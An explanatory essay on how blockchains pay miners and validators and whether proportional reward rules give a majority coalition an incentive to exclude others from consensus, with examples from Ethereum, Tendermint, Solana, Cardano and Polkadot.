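# Proportional rewards for miners and validators, and the incentive to exclude others from consensus

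## How miners and validators are paid, and what exclusion from consensus means

A blockchain is a record of payments and other transactions that many computers keep in common, with no bank or company in charge. The people who run these computers do it for money, which the system pays in its own coin, roughly in proportion to the computing power or deposited coins each person contributes. Suppose ten participants of equal size maintain a blockchain and earn 10 coins each per day. Six of them then start ignoring messages from the other four and continue the chain among themselves, so the four earn nothing. Who now gets the 40 coins a day that the four used to earn?

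If the six divide the 40 coins, each one's pay rises from 10 to 16.67, so the payment rule gives them a reason to exclude the others. If nobody gets the 40 coins, each of the six still earns 10. A designer can also write the rule so that the six lose money. Real chains use different rules, and Ethereum, the largest chain that runs on deposited coins, applies different rules to different parts of a participant's income.

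### Blocks, miners and validators

A block is a batch of transactions. Each block contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the block before it, so the blocks form a chain, and nobody can alter an old block without redoing every block after it. Many people can propose the next block, so they need a procedure, called consensus, for agreeing on one chain.

In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that launched the first blockchain, Nakamoto weighted participants by computing power instead of counting each one equally, because one person can run thousands of computers. In this system, known as proof of work, participants called miners race to find a number that, when included in a block, makes the block's hash begin with a required run of zeros. Miners can find it only by trial and error, so a miner with a tenth of the computing power finds about a tenth of the blocks. When two versions of the chain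 compete, everyone follows the longer one, meaning the one that took more computing work to produce.

Proof of stake replaces computing power with money. A participant, called a validator, locks up coins as its stake, and its influence grows with the stake. In both systems, a participant's voting power is its share of the total computing power or stake, so all voting powers sum to 1. Each of the ten participants above has a voting power of 0.1.

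Ethereum has almost one million validators (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2026, *Wonderboom*). It divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch. For each slot, the protocol randomly picks one validator, with odds proportional to stake, as the proposer, who makes the block. Every validator also casts one vote per epoch, called an attestation. This signed message names the block the validator considers the newest in the chain (the head) and two checkpoints, a source and a target, which are blocks that mark epoch boundaries.

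The checkpoint votes produce finality, the point after which participants treat a block as permanent. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) proposed that validators with at least two-thirds of the total stake must vote for a link from an already accepted checkpoint to a later one. The later checkpoint is then justified, and it becomes final once another two-thirds vote links it to its direct successor. The threshold is two-thirds because any two groups that each hold that much of the stake have at least a third of the total in common, so two rival checkpoints can both reach the threshold only if that third voted for both.

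Validators sign their votes, so two contradictory votes signed by the same validator prove that it cheated. The protocol then destroys some or all of that validator's stake, a penalty called slashing.

Tendermint, the consensus protocol used by the Cosmos family of chains, requires validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power to sign each block before the chain moves on. Once they sign, the block is final.

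### Payment by lottery and payment for votes

Miners and validators earn new coins created by the protocol (new issuance) and fees that users pay to have their transactions processed. In Nakamoto's design for Bitcoin, the first transaction in each block creates new coins for the miner who made the block. That miner also keeps the fees, and the other miners get nothing for that block.

Miners and validators are paid by lottery. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) and *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) both assume this in their mathematical models of censorship. A participant with voting power v makes the next block with probability v. If a block pays 1, the participant's expected reward per block is v, so rewards are exactly proportional to voting power, but only on average. Over 100 blocks, a miner with v = 0.1 expects 10 wins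 with a standard deviation of 3, so 7 or 13 wins would be unremarkable. Over 10,000 blocks, it expects 1,000 wins with a standard deviation of about 30. The variation shrinks relative to the expected total as more blocks are made, though a small miner may wait very long for its rewards to even out.

The alternative is to pay validators for their votes. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) describes the original Tendermint design in detail. In that design, the protocol splits a block's transaction fees, in proportion to voting power, among the validators whose signatures for that block appear in the next one. A validator whose signature always appears therefore earns its exact share of each block's fees, and a missing signature leaves more for the other validators. Chains that run Tendermint today set their own payment rules in a separate layer of software.

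Ethereum combines the two methods. Attestations bring in 84.4% of a validator's expected reward, according to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical handbook on the protocol. Another 12.5% comes from proposing blocks, and 3.1% from occasional service on a sync committee, a group of 512 validators whose signatures let lightweight software follow the chain. Validators are paid for attestations every epoch, while block proposers are chosen by lottery. The proposer's reward also depends on votes, since it is one-seventh of what goes to the validators whose work the block records. The handbook calculates that if 500,000 validators each stake 32 ether and never make a mistake, the average validator earns 1.33 ether a year, the unluckiest tenth earn less than 1.22, and the luckiest tenth earn more than 1.47.

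These rewards are all newly issued ether. The proposer also collects priority fees, which users add to get their transactions in sooner, and sometimes MEV. MEV, originally short for "miner extractable value", is the profit available to whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block, for instance by buying a coin just before someone else's large purchase. Fees and MEV move existing ether from users to the proposer. Since only the proposer receives them, they belong wholly to the part of a validator's income that depends on being randomly chosen to propose a block.

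Miners and validators both depend on their competitors to get paid. A miner's new coins have value only if other miners build on its block, and a validator earns a reward for its vote only if a proposer includes that vote in a block.

### How a majority shuts the others out

The attack Yeo and Zhang describe changes only whom coalition members communicate with. Members exchange messages with everyone as usual until the attack begins, then send messages only to each other and accept messages only from each other.

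Take proof of work first, with six miners of equal size against four.

1. One of the four finds a block and broadcasts it.
2. The six ignore it and go on working from the block before it. Miners accept a block by building on it, so a refusal to build is a rejection.
3. The four extend their own block, and the chain now has two branches. The four may be ahead for a while.
4. The six have 60% of the computing power, so their branch grows half as fast again as the other and sooner or later overtakes it. Every miner who follows the longest-chain rule then switches to it, including the four.

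The blocks on the abandoned branch drop out of the record, along with the new coins in them. By Nakamoto's calculation, the side with more mining power is certain to catch up eventually in such a race, however far behind it is. A side with 40% of the power that is z blocks behind catches up with probability (2/3)^z, which is 13% from five blocks behind and under 2% from ten. Nakamoto had a dishonest minority in mind, but the same odds apply whichever side is honest.

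Avarikioti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of censorship in proof of stake: proposer censorship, which keeps a validator's block out of the chain, and vote censorship, which keeps its votes out of other validators' blocks. When one of the four proposes a block in Ethereum, the six do not attest to it (vote for it), and the next proposer among the six builds on the block before it. Ethereum's software follows the branch with the greatest weight of votes, so a coalition with more than half of the stake decides which branch survives. When one of the six proposes a block, it leaves out the four's attestations.

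A validator also loses some of its reward if its attestation is included late. The vote for the head of the chain earns a reward only if the next block includes it, and the vote for the source checkpoint must be included within five slots. If other validators keep the attestation out permanently, Ethereum also deducts as much as the source and target votes would have earned, according to the ethereum.org page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*. An excluded Ethereum validator therefore gradually loses its deposit as well as its income, while an excluded miner loses its income and the money it spent on electricity.

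The protocol makes these deductions because it can use only what is recorded on the chain, where the four excluded validators look exactly like validators whose machines have broken down. This limits what any payment rule can do about the attack. Many Cosmos chains also remove a validator from the set, and can take part of its stake, when its signatures appear in too few recent blocks, so validators excluded by others can be fined for downtime.

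If six of ten equal validators on Ethereum exclude the other four, they hold 60% of the stake, which is enough to control which blocks enter the chain but less than the two-thirds needed to make blocks final. After more than four epochs without finality, an emergency rule called the inactivity leak starts draining the stake of validators whose votes are missing, and it continues until the remaining voters hold more than two-thirds. If the six hold 60 units of stake and the four hold 40, the four's stake has to fall below 30, since 60 is two-thirds of 90. The four therefore lose a quarter of their deposits before finality returns. The six lose income too, because Ethereum pays nobody for attestations during a leak, according to eth2book.info.

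In Tendermint the same six could not run the chain at all, because no block would gather enough signatures. The chain would halt and nobody would earn rewards. A seventh member would take the coalition past the two-thirds threshold in both systems. The ethereum.org page *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* lists the same thresholds for a single attacker: more than a third of the stake can block finality, more than half can dominate the choice of branch, and two-thirds can finalise whatever the attacker likes. Yeo and Zhang instead use one general threshold t, at least one half, above which a group can keep the system working without anyone else.

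A validator can sometimes exclude others without being part of a majority that does so. A Tendermint proposer has to record signatures from more than two-thirds of the voting power for the previous block, and it may leave out the rest. With ten equal validators it needs seven signatures, so a single proposer can leave out three others. Later proposers cannot repair the omission, as Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out, because each block records signatures only for the block directly before it. In Ethereum a later proposer can still include an omitted vote, usually for less pay. A majority can make the exclusion permanent by also discarding the blocks of honest proposers who would undo it.

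### Transaction censorship, double spending and slashing

In writing about blockchains, "censorship" more often means that proposers leave particular users' transactions out of their blocks, perhaps because a government has sanctioned those users or because the proposers can gain MEV by doing so. This is transaction-level censorship. Excluding validators or miners, which targets their income, is consensus-level censorship. It also censors some transactions, since an excluded validator's blocks disappear along with the transactions in them, whereas a proposer can refuse a transaction and still count every validator's vote.

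The two kinds of exclusion also differ in how hard they are to sustain. A single proposer that refuses a transaction only delays it, because the next honest proposer will include it. A coalition needs at least a third of the voting power to keep a transaction out of a Tendermint chain indefinitely, because it must deny a quorum to every block that contains the transaction.

Protecting transactions from exclusion does not necessarily protect validators' attestations. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) reported that Ethereum's developers had chosen FOCIL as the main change to consensus in a future upgrade, Hegotá. FOCIL lets groups of validators list transactions that a block has to include, but it does not oblige a proposer to include anybody's attestation. It is also not close to use, because Hegotá comes after another upgrade, Glamsterdam. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam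 Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that Glamsterdam was still on test networks in late November 2026, with no date for the main network.

Double spending defrauds a payee. The attacker pays a merchant, waits for the goods, and then gets the network to switch to a branch of the chain that doesn't include the payment. A majority of miners could do this by discarding blocks, which is also how they exclude other miners. But a coalition that only wants other miners' rewards doesn't need to reverse any payments, and users may notice little beyond slower service.

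Slashing punishes a validator for what it has signed. Ethereum slashes a validator that proposes two different blocks for one slot, votes twice for the same target, or casts a vote whose span of checkpoints surrounds that of an earlier vote. The loss ranges from a small fraction of the deposit for an isolated offence to all of it when many validators offend together. Validators are not slashed for being absent, so the four excluded validators suffer missed rewards, penalties and perhaps the leak, but not slashing. The six also avoid slashing, because each of them proposes one block when its turn comes and casts one vote per epoch, which leaves the four with no contradictory signatures to submit as evidence.

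## Why rewards are proportional to power

In Bitcoin mining, every guess has the same chance of winning, so miners earn in proportion to their computing power without anyone having to calculate it. A protocol could still use a different rule. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) describes a protocol that also records near misses, which are guesses whose hash has almost enough zeros. If near misses are a thousand times as common as full solutions, the number each miner submits gives a good estimate of its computing power, and the protocol can apply any continuous formula to those estimates. In proof of stake, the protocol already has a record of each validator's stake. Proportional rewards are therefore a choice, and the main argument for them is that every other rule gives participants a reason to misrepresent who they are.

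### What a payment rule should satisfy

Chen and colleagues treat a payment rule as a function. Its input is a list of the miners' computing powers, in whole units, and its output is each miner's expected reward from a block that pays one unit in total. No reward can be negative. They then consider four requirements, or axioms:

- Symmetry: a miner's reward depends on the powers in the list and not on anyone's name or place in it.
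- Budget balance: in the strong form, the rewards add up to exactly one unit. In the weak form they add up to at most one, so the protocol may keep some back.
- Sybil-proofness ("sybil" is the usual word for a fake identity): a miner cannot raise its total reward by replacing itself with several identities whose combined power is no greater than its own.
- Collusion-proofness: a group of miners cannot gain by replacing themselves with a single miner whose power is no greater than their total.

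Collusion-proofness comes in three grades. The most demanding lets members divide the reward in any way, so the merged miner must never earn more than its members earned separately. The other two assume that members divide the reward in proportion to power, as many mining pools do. Strong collusion-proofness means that a merger can never make one member better off without making another worse off, while weak collusion-proofness means only that it can never make every member better off.

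Their main theorem is that the proportional rule is the only symmetric, strongly budget-balanced and sybil-proof rule that is also weakly collusion-proof, provided that miners care only about their average reward. The proportional rule also meets the strictest form of collusion-proofness, but the theorem requires only the weak form. This makes the result stronger, because a designer who requires only weak collusion-proofness alongside the other properties must still use the proportional rule.

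A small example shows how other rules fail. Suppose there are ten units of computing power. Six miners have one unit each, and the other four units belong either to one large miner or to four more one-unit miners. The table gives the share of the reward that goes to those four units.

| Payment rule | Held by one miner | Held by four miners |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square of power | 16/22 = 72.7% | 4/10 = 40% |
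| Proportional to power | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Proportional to the square root of power | 2/8 = 25% | 4/10 = 40% |

If rewards were proportional to the square of power, four of ten equal miners could merge and raise their combined share from 40% to 72.7%, cutting the other six from 60% to 27.3%, so everyone would want to merge. Making rewards proportional to the square root of power appears to favor small miners. But a miner with 40% of the power, competing with six that have 10% each, could raise its share from 25% to 40% by posing as four small miners. A blockchain that anyone can join cannot tell the difference, so rewarding large miners less per unit of power only makes them hide their size.

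The right-hand column is the same for all three rules, and the proof of the theorem starts from this fact. When every miner has one unit, symmetry and strong budget balance force equal shares, here 10% each. If a rule paid a four-unit miner more than 40%, four one-unit miners could merge, divide the proceeds equally and all gain. If it paid less than 40%, the large miner would split into four. The rule must therefore pay exactly 40%, and symmetry divides the other 60% equally among the remaining six miners. If a list has two large miners, splitting one of them into single units leaves a list with one large miner, for which we already know the payments. The same argument then fixes the reward of the miner that was split. Repeating this step covers any number of large miners.

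Leshno and Strack (2020) reached a similar result in *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem*. They started from three axioms: miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate, and have no incentive to assume multiple identities. Every protocol that satisfies these axioms must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin.

### Miners who dislike risk

Both results change if miners care about the variation in their income as well as the average. Suppose two miners each have a 10% chance of winning one coin, and their satisfaction equals the square root of the amount they receive. Alone, each has an expected satisfaction of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If they merge and split the coin, each has a 20% chance of receiving half a coin, so their expected satisfaction rises to 0.2 × 0.707 = 0.141. They therefore merge, even though each still expects to earn 0.1 coins on average.

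Miners are risk-averse if each extra coin is worth less to them than the one before. Chen and colleagues prove that, when miners are risk-averse and one miner wins the whole reward, the only symmetric, sybil-proof and weakly budget-balanced rule that is even weakly collusion-proof is the one that pays nobody anything. Leshno and Strack also derive an impossibility result for risk-averse miners, and *Anonymized risk sharing* (2022) points out that their axioms are likewise about probabilities. Mining pools are the practical consequence. A small miner on its own might wait twenty years for its first block, so most miners join a pool that pays them regularly.

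The problem disappears if the protocol pays each miner a fixed fraction of every block's reward instead of a chance at all of it. Miners then don't need pools to smooth their income, and the proportional rule is again the only one that satisfies the axioms. The protocol can still choose who makes the block by lottery. Ethereum pays validators for attestations in much the same way, and chooses proposers by lottery.

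### Proportional pay as a contest

The axioms take each miner's power as given. To model how much power people will buy when the reward is proportional, economists use the Tullock contest, which Gordon Tullock introduced in the 1970s. Each player i spends an amount b_i and wins a prize with probability b_i divided by everyone's total spending. Losers do not get their money back.

*Tullock Contests in the Wild* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2025) shows that proof of work and proof of stake both fit this model. Miners spend money on hardware and electricity, and validators give up what their locked coins could have earned elsewhere. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (2025) says that every open-membership ledger its authors know of runs a Tullock contest in some resource.

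The contest is sybil-proof because a unit of spending buys the same chance of winning under any name. It also lets less efficient players cover their costs. In an ordinary auction the most efficient bidder would win every time, but in a Tullock contest returns diminish. A player that accounts for half of all spending and then doubles its own only raises its share to two-thirds. How many players survive depends on how unequal they are. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, in *Centralization in Block-Building and Proposer-Builder Separation*, calculate that if at least ten block producers can earn 90% as much from a block as the best one, none will hold more than about 17.5% of the stake. They also find that when some producers consistently earn more per block and reinvest it, stake gradually concentrates in their hands. Garimidi and colleagues leave open whether Tullock contests are the best,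 or the only, sybil-proof way to spread control widely.

Competition in this model also leaves players with thin profits, which gives them a reason to exclude others. With n identical players and a prize R, each player's best response to the others is to spend R(n − 1)/n². For ten players and a prize of 100 coins, each spends 9 coins, expects to win 10 and keeps 1. Suppose six of them exclude the other four while the prize stays at 100. Each of the six now expects to win 16.67 coins for the same 9 coins of spending, so profit rises from 1 coin to 7.67. The six will then compete harder against each other, raising their spending to 13.89 coins each under the formula. Each still keeps 2.78 coins, almost three times the original profit, as long as the six can keep the other four out.

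### What economists know about sabotage

A contestant can do better by working harder or by making a rival do worse. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the research, calls the second option sabotage when it is deliberate and costly. Sabotage can help a contestant because the chances of winning add up to 1, so when one contestant's chance falls, the others' combined chance rises by the same amount. In the standard model, a contestant keeps adding sabotage until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, and a bigger gap between the rewards for winning and losing leads to more sabotage.

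Laboratory experiments and evidence from sport largely support this. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes a study of 1,422 judo fights in which unsportsmanlike blocking became more common after a 2009 rule change reduced the penalty for it. There is little field evidence outside sport because saboteurs hide what they do. Validators also differ from athletes in that most run standard software, which someone would have to change before any sabotage could start.

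Most of the studies that Chowdhury and Gürtler review find that contestants target the most able rival, who poses the greatest threat. But in a two-player model, *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (2024) finds that the more productive player does not always suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the players are closely matched.

Sabotage is likely to be limited in a large contest. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, because the saboteur pays the whole cost while all the remaining rivals share the benefit. Suppose one of ten equal validators knocks out another, and the victim's 10 coins are split equally among the remaining nine. The saboteur collects 1.11 coins, and the other eight share the rest without paying anything. With three equal validators, the saboteur would collect half of the victim's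 earnings.

Research on mining pools points to a similar conclusion. *An Eye for an Eye* (2019) finds that a large pool would not profit directly from using sabotage to put a small one out of business, because the small pool's miners would move to other pools and keep competing. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (2019) describes another model, in which pools choose between buying more computing power and flooding a rival's servers with traffic. Which choice is more profitable depends on how computing power is divided among the pools, and under some conditions neither pool attacks.

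In *The Miner's Dilemma*, Eyal (2014) analyses an attack in which a mining pool sends some of its members to join a rival pool, where they collect a share of the income but withhold the solutions they find. Eyal proved that it is not stable for all pools to refrain from attacking, since at least one could gain by starting. With two pools, or any number of identical ones, there is a stable outcome in which they all attack each other and all earn less than if none had. Yet pools at the time apparently did not attack each other, which suggests that payoff calculations alone are not a reliable guide to how pools behave.

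Konrad's argument is much weaker against a majority coalition. A coalition that ignores everyone else's blocks leaves no bystanders, because it harms every miner outside it and all its members share both the cost and the gain. An excluded miner also cannot escape by switching pools, unless the new pool belongs to the coalition.

Sabotage can also reduce the total that the saboteur later takes a share of, as when people divide what they jointly produce. Bevia and Corchon (2006) studied this case in *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents* and found that, other things being equal, sharing by contribution still gives more incentive to sabotage than equal sharing does. A blockchain cannot switch to equal sharing, because if each identity got the same amount, participants would create more identities.

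### Do the axioms cover exclusion?

The theorems showing that the proportional rule is collusion-proof define collusion narrowly, so they don't rule out a majority gaining from other kinds of collusion. In all three grades defined by Chen and colleagues, some miners merge into one and may divide the proceeds among themselves, while the powers of all the other miners stay the same.

Suppose ten miners each have one unit of power. If six of them merge into one miner with six units, the proportional rule still pays them 60% of the reward. If the six instead exclude the other four, only their six units remain, and the rule pays them 100%. The axioms rule out a gain from merging but don't limit the gain from exclusion. Sybil-proofness doesn't limit it either, because it concerns only what a miner does with its own power. Leshno and Strack's three axioms concern anonymity, consolidation and multiple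 identities, not exclusion.

This limits what the theorems cover but doesn't make them wrong. Chen and colleagues consider only how a single block is made, while a majority in proof of work may need many blocks to outrun the miners it excludes.

Weak collusion-proofness doesn't even prevent a rule from taking away all the income of miners who didn't collude. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rule that pays everyone proportionally unless one miner has more than half of the power, in which case that miner gets its proportional share and the others get nothing. Six of ten equal miners could merge under this rule and leave the other four with nothing, without losing anything themselves. The rule is symmetric, weakly budget-balanced, sybil-proof and weakly collusion-proof. It isn't strongly collusion-proof, but only because the four could then join the merger and gain while the six lost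 nothing.

Suppose a designer added an axiom that no majority can raise its total reward by removing everyone else from the list. With ten equal miners, any six would then have to earn at least as much with the other four present as without them. Strong budget balance gives the six the whole unit once the four are gone, but symmetry gives them only 60% of it beforehand. No symmetric rule that always pays out in full can therefore satisfy the new axiom, whether or not the rule is proportional. The incentive to exclude others arises because the total reward is fixed, and dividing it differently would not remove that incentive.

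The way out is to give up paying in full. Chen and colleagues prove a second theorem for rules that may hold some of the reward back. The only symmetric, weakly budget-balanced, sybil-proof and strongly collusion-proof rules pay a miner with power h_i

c(H) × h_i / H,

where H is the total power taking part and c(H) is the fraction of the unit that the protocol pays out. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as H rises, because if it did, a miner could earn more by switching some of its machines off. Contest theory has a counterpart: according to *One Node, Two Roles* (2026), Chung was the first to study Tullock contests in which the prize grows with total spending, in 1996.

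Bitcoin's rule has c(H) = 1 for every H. If c(H) were H/10 for totals up to ten units, each unit of power would earn a tenth of the reward however many others took part. The six would still get 60% after excluding the four, and the remaining 40% would not be paid out. If c(H) rose more steeply, excluding the four would lose the six money. All of these rules are proportional and satisfy the same axioms, but they give a majority different incentives to exclude others.

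A rule of this kind needs a benchmark for full participation, because c(H) cannot exceed 1 however much power joins. Such a benchmark is hard to set in proof of work, where anyone can add machines and the protocol has no register of who should be mining. A proof-of-stake protocol has a register of deposits, so it can compare the stake that voted with the stake that could have voted.

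## Where an excluded validator's share goes

A coalition's profit from excluding others depends mainly on what the protocol does with the pay that the excluded validators would have received.

### The condition for an immediate gain

Let V be the coalition's share of the voting power, and let f(V) be the total the protocol pays out over some period when only the coalition takes part. Set f(1) = 1, so that the protocol pays the normal amount when everyone takes part. The function f corresponds to c(H) in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, with power measured as a share of the total.

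A member with voting power v earns v when everyone takes part. Once the others are gone, the coalition's members divide f(V) in proportion to their power, so the same member earns

v × f(V) / V.

The member gains if f(V) is greater than V, breaks even if the two are equal, and loses if f(V) is smaller. The member's size v doesn't affect the comparison, so every member's income changes by the same percentage.

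Suppose a coalition holds 60% of the voting power and the protocol normally pays 100 coins a day, so the coalition earns 60 and everyone else earns 40. The table shows what happens when the coalition excludes everyone else.

| What the protocol does | f(V) | Coalition's daily income | Income of a member with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the usual total to whoever is left (a fixed pot) | 1 | 100 | 16.7 |
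| Does not issue the absent validators' pay | V | 60 | 10 |
| Also scales each remaining validator's pay by participation | V² | 36 | 6 |

The excluded validators lose their 40 coins in every row.

The total has to cover a period of time, not a single block. Yeo and Zhang assume a fixed reward per block and one new block at every time step, however many participants remain. A member's expected reward then rises from v to v/V, as with a fixed pot. But some chains assign each time slot to one proposer in advance. If a 60% coalition discards everyone else's blocks on such a chain, about 40 of every 100 slots stay empty. The coalition still makes only 60 blocks, so a fixed reward per block earns it 60 coins, the same as before. (In proof of work, the result depends on how the protocol adjusts the difficulty of mining.)

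Total fees and MEV stay roughly fixed even when slots are empty. A user whose transaction was in a discarded block still wants it processed, so the transaction waits for the coalition's next block and the coalition collects the fee. Some trading opportunities may disappear in the meantime, but users may also bid more for space in the remaining blocks.

### Ethereum

For each of the three votes in an Ethereum attestation, the protocol multiplies the validator's reward by the share of all stake that voted the same way. In an example from eth2book.info's *Rewards*, a validator whose correct vote for the head matches 75% of the stake receives 75% of the full reward. If a share V of the stake takes part and each participant receives a fraction V of its full reward, total rewards are V² of the maximum, so they fall by 19% when 10% of validators go offline.

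The handbook explains that this scaling gives validators a reason to help each other with unpaid work, such as passing on messages and combining signatures. It also lists the scaling among the features Ethereum's designers chose partly to discourage attacks on other validators' income.

Rewards for proposers and sync committees scale differently. A proposer earns a fixed amount for each vote it includes, so the rewards for proposing follow f(V) = V, and leaving out 30% of the votes costs the proposer 30% of that income. *Properties of issuance offsets and increased penalties under low/zero/negative issuance policies*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, explains that proposers are paid per vote because they could otherwise leave out other validators' votes, costing those validators money, at no cost to themselves.

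These rules apply in full only while the chain is finalising blocks, which requires two-thirds of the stake. So suppose seven of ten equal validators exclude the other three, and normal issuance is 100 coins. Total attestation rewards fall from 84.4 coins to 41.3, and proposer and sync committee rewards fall from 15.6 to 10.9. The seven earn 52.3 coins between them, about a quarter less than the 70 they earned when all ten took part.

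The coalition's real loss would be larger, because it also discards the other three's blocks, which leaves 30% of slots empty. Coalition members get nothing for head votes cast just before an empty slot, because no block includes those votes in time. Sync committee members earn rewards per block, so they also lose money when slots are empty.

Fees and MEV could make up for this only if they were at least 37% of validators' normal income. *EIP-8363* (pintail, de Tychey and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal to reduce Ethereum's issuance, puts validators' earnings at about 2.62% a year from new issuance and at most 0.20% from fees and MEV, which makes fees and MEV about 7% of their income. Even if the seven collected all the fees and MEV, their total income would fall from 70 to about 56.

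That margin could shrink under the proposal, which would destroy part of validators' rewards to discourage people from staking more than half of all ether. Pintail and colleagues calculate that if staking settled at 40% of the supply, issuance would still provide at least 80% of the yield, leaving up to 20% from fees and MEV. More of each validator's income would then behave like a share of a fixed pot.

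Unissued ether also benefits the coalition, because it leaves every existing coin with a slightly larger share of the supply. Validators have staked about a third of all ether, so a coalition that owned 60% of the stake would own about 20% of the supply. If the protocol does not issue 40 coins, the coalition benefits about as much as if it had received 8, provided the total value of all ether stays the same. Under f(V) = V, excluding others therefore doesn't change how many coins the coalition earns, but slightly increases its share of the supply. Under f(V) = V², the protocol leaves 64 coins unissued, which is worth 12.8 coins to the coalition, only about half of the 24 it gives up. A staking company gets little of this benefit, because most of the ether it stakes belongs to its customers.

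### When more than a third of Ethereum's stake is excluded

If a coalition with 60% of the stake excludes everyone else, the inactivity leak stops all attestation rewards, but proposers and sync committees still earn their usual rewards. For every 100 coins normally issued, the coalition's income falls from 60 coins to at most 9.4, plus fees and MEV.

Ethereum withholds attestation rewards during an inactivity leak to make it more expensive to cause one deliberately. As eth2book.info's *Inactivity leak* explains, an attacker might start a leak by censoring other validators or knocking them offline, and keep voting while those validators lose their deposits.

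The leak starts slowly and speeds up. Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch in which its vote is missing. In each epoch the protocol deducts the validator's balance times its score, divided by 4 × 2^24, or about 67 million. After t epochs, an absent validator has roughly this fraction of its stake left:

e^(−t² / 2^25)

At 225 epochs a day, the validator loses about 0.15% of its stake in the first day, 7% in the first week and 25% in just under 14 days. At that point the coalition holds two-thirds of the remaining stake, and the chain can finalise blocks again.

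Two weeks without attestation rewards cost the coalition less than 0.1% of its stake, while the excluded validators lose a quarter of theirs. The protocol destroys the ether they lose, so none of it goes directly to the coalition. But that ether is a tenth of all the ether originally staked, or about 3% of all ether. If the total value of ether did not change, each remaining coin would be worth about 3% more, a gain far larger than the coalition's loss. A fall of a little over 3% in ether's total value would cancel this gain, and two weeks without finality could easily cause a larger fall.

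The penalties continue after finality returns, because an absent validator's score falls by only 12 per epoch. In this example, the score takes more than 1,000 epochs to reach zero, and the excluded validators lose about another tenth of their remaining stake in that time. The coalition ends up with about 69% of the total stake. Eth2book.info says the designers wanted this buffer so that the chain would not slip in and out of finality as a few validators came and went. Attestation rewards resume, but they still scale with participation, so each member earns almost a third less per vote than before the attack.

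This sequence has never run to completion on Ethereum's main network. The first leak there came in May 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs (less than an hour). That was far too short to drain a noticeable amount of stake.

### Solana, Cardano, Polkadot and Cosmos

Until October 2026, Solana's staking code divided a fixed sum of new coins among validators in proportion to their points. A validator earned one credit for each successful vote, and its points were its credits multiplied by its stake, as Rated's *Annual Percentage Yield (APY)* describes. If a coalition held 60% of the points and the other 40% disappeared, each remaining point was worth two-thirds more, and the coalition's income rose from 60% to 100% of the sum.

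Solana's validators switched to a new consensus protocol, Alpenglow, on 21 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Solana Validators Adopt Anza’s Alpenglow Upgrade Targeting 150-Millisecond Finality*, 2026). In the reward code that Solana published before the switch, the reward for a vote is the validator's share of the total stake, including the stake of validators who did not vote, multiplied by the new coins for that slot. Half goes to the voter and half to the leader (Solana's term for a proposer) who records the vote. Nobody receives either half for a missing vote, so f(V) = V. That version calculated rewards but did not yet pay them, and the live rule may differ in its details.

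A coalition that also discarded other leaders' blocks would probably lose money under Alpenglow. *SIMD-0326*, the Alpenglow proposal by Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, specifies that the leader eight slots later collects the votes for each slot. If the coalition discards that leader's block, its own members' votes for the earlier slot also go unrecorded. A 60% coalition would then collect 60% of the vote rewards in only about 60% of slots, or 36 coins out of 100.

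The coalition might recover this money later. Kniep and colleagues say that validators who fail to vote risk removal from the active set. If their stake then no longer counted towards the total, the coalition would hold all the remaining stake and could collect all 100 coins. A rule that makes exclusion neutral or costly at first can therefore reward it after the excluded validators are removed.

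Cardano pays rewards from a reserve of unreleased coins. Every five days it takes 0.3% of the reserve and multiplies that amount by the ratio of blocks made to blocks expected, capped at 1. Henin (2026), in *Treasury and pool-pot distribution*, describes this multiplier as a way to discourage sabotage. A fifth of the result goes to a treasury, and the rest is available to stake pools, which make blocks on behalf of many coin holders.

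If a coalition with 60% of the stake discards everyone else's blocks, Cardano's multiplier for missing blocks falls to 0.6. But Cardano also adjusts each pool's reward for its "apparent performance", which is its share of the blocks actually made divided by its share of the stake. The coalition now makes every block with 60% of the stake, so its apparent performance rises to 1.67. The two adjustments cancel out, and the coalition still earns 60% of the full reward. Without the multiplier for missing blocks, it would earn 100%.

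The coins that Cardano withholds stay in the reserve and pay for later rewards, so a coalition that kept control would eventually receive some of them. The reserve releases 0.3% of its balance every five days, so half of a withheld sum would take more than three years to come out.

Cardano already leaves a large part of its rewards unpaid. In one five-day epoch in April 2026, pools and their backers received 6.78 million of the 15.39 million ada available to them. Henin attributes most of the gap to people who hold ada but do not stake it. *CIP 163*, a proposal to change this, would pay out the whole sum each epoch, except the money withheld for missing blocks, and share the rewards of inactive accounts among active ones. The coalition would therefore not receive the excluded pools' share. But an account stays active by making transactions, so a coalition that could block them for long enough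 might make it appear inactive.

Polkadot divides each day's staking payout in proportion to "era points", which validators earn for tasks such as making and checking blocks. According to Polkadot's documentation, validators assigned to check blocks from connected chains tend to earn more points, so payouts vary even among validators who do everything right. The payout is a fixed pot, so if some validators earn no points, the others divide all of it.

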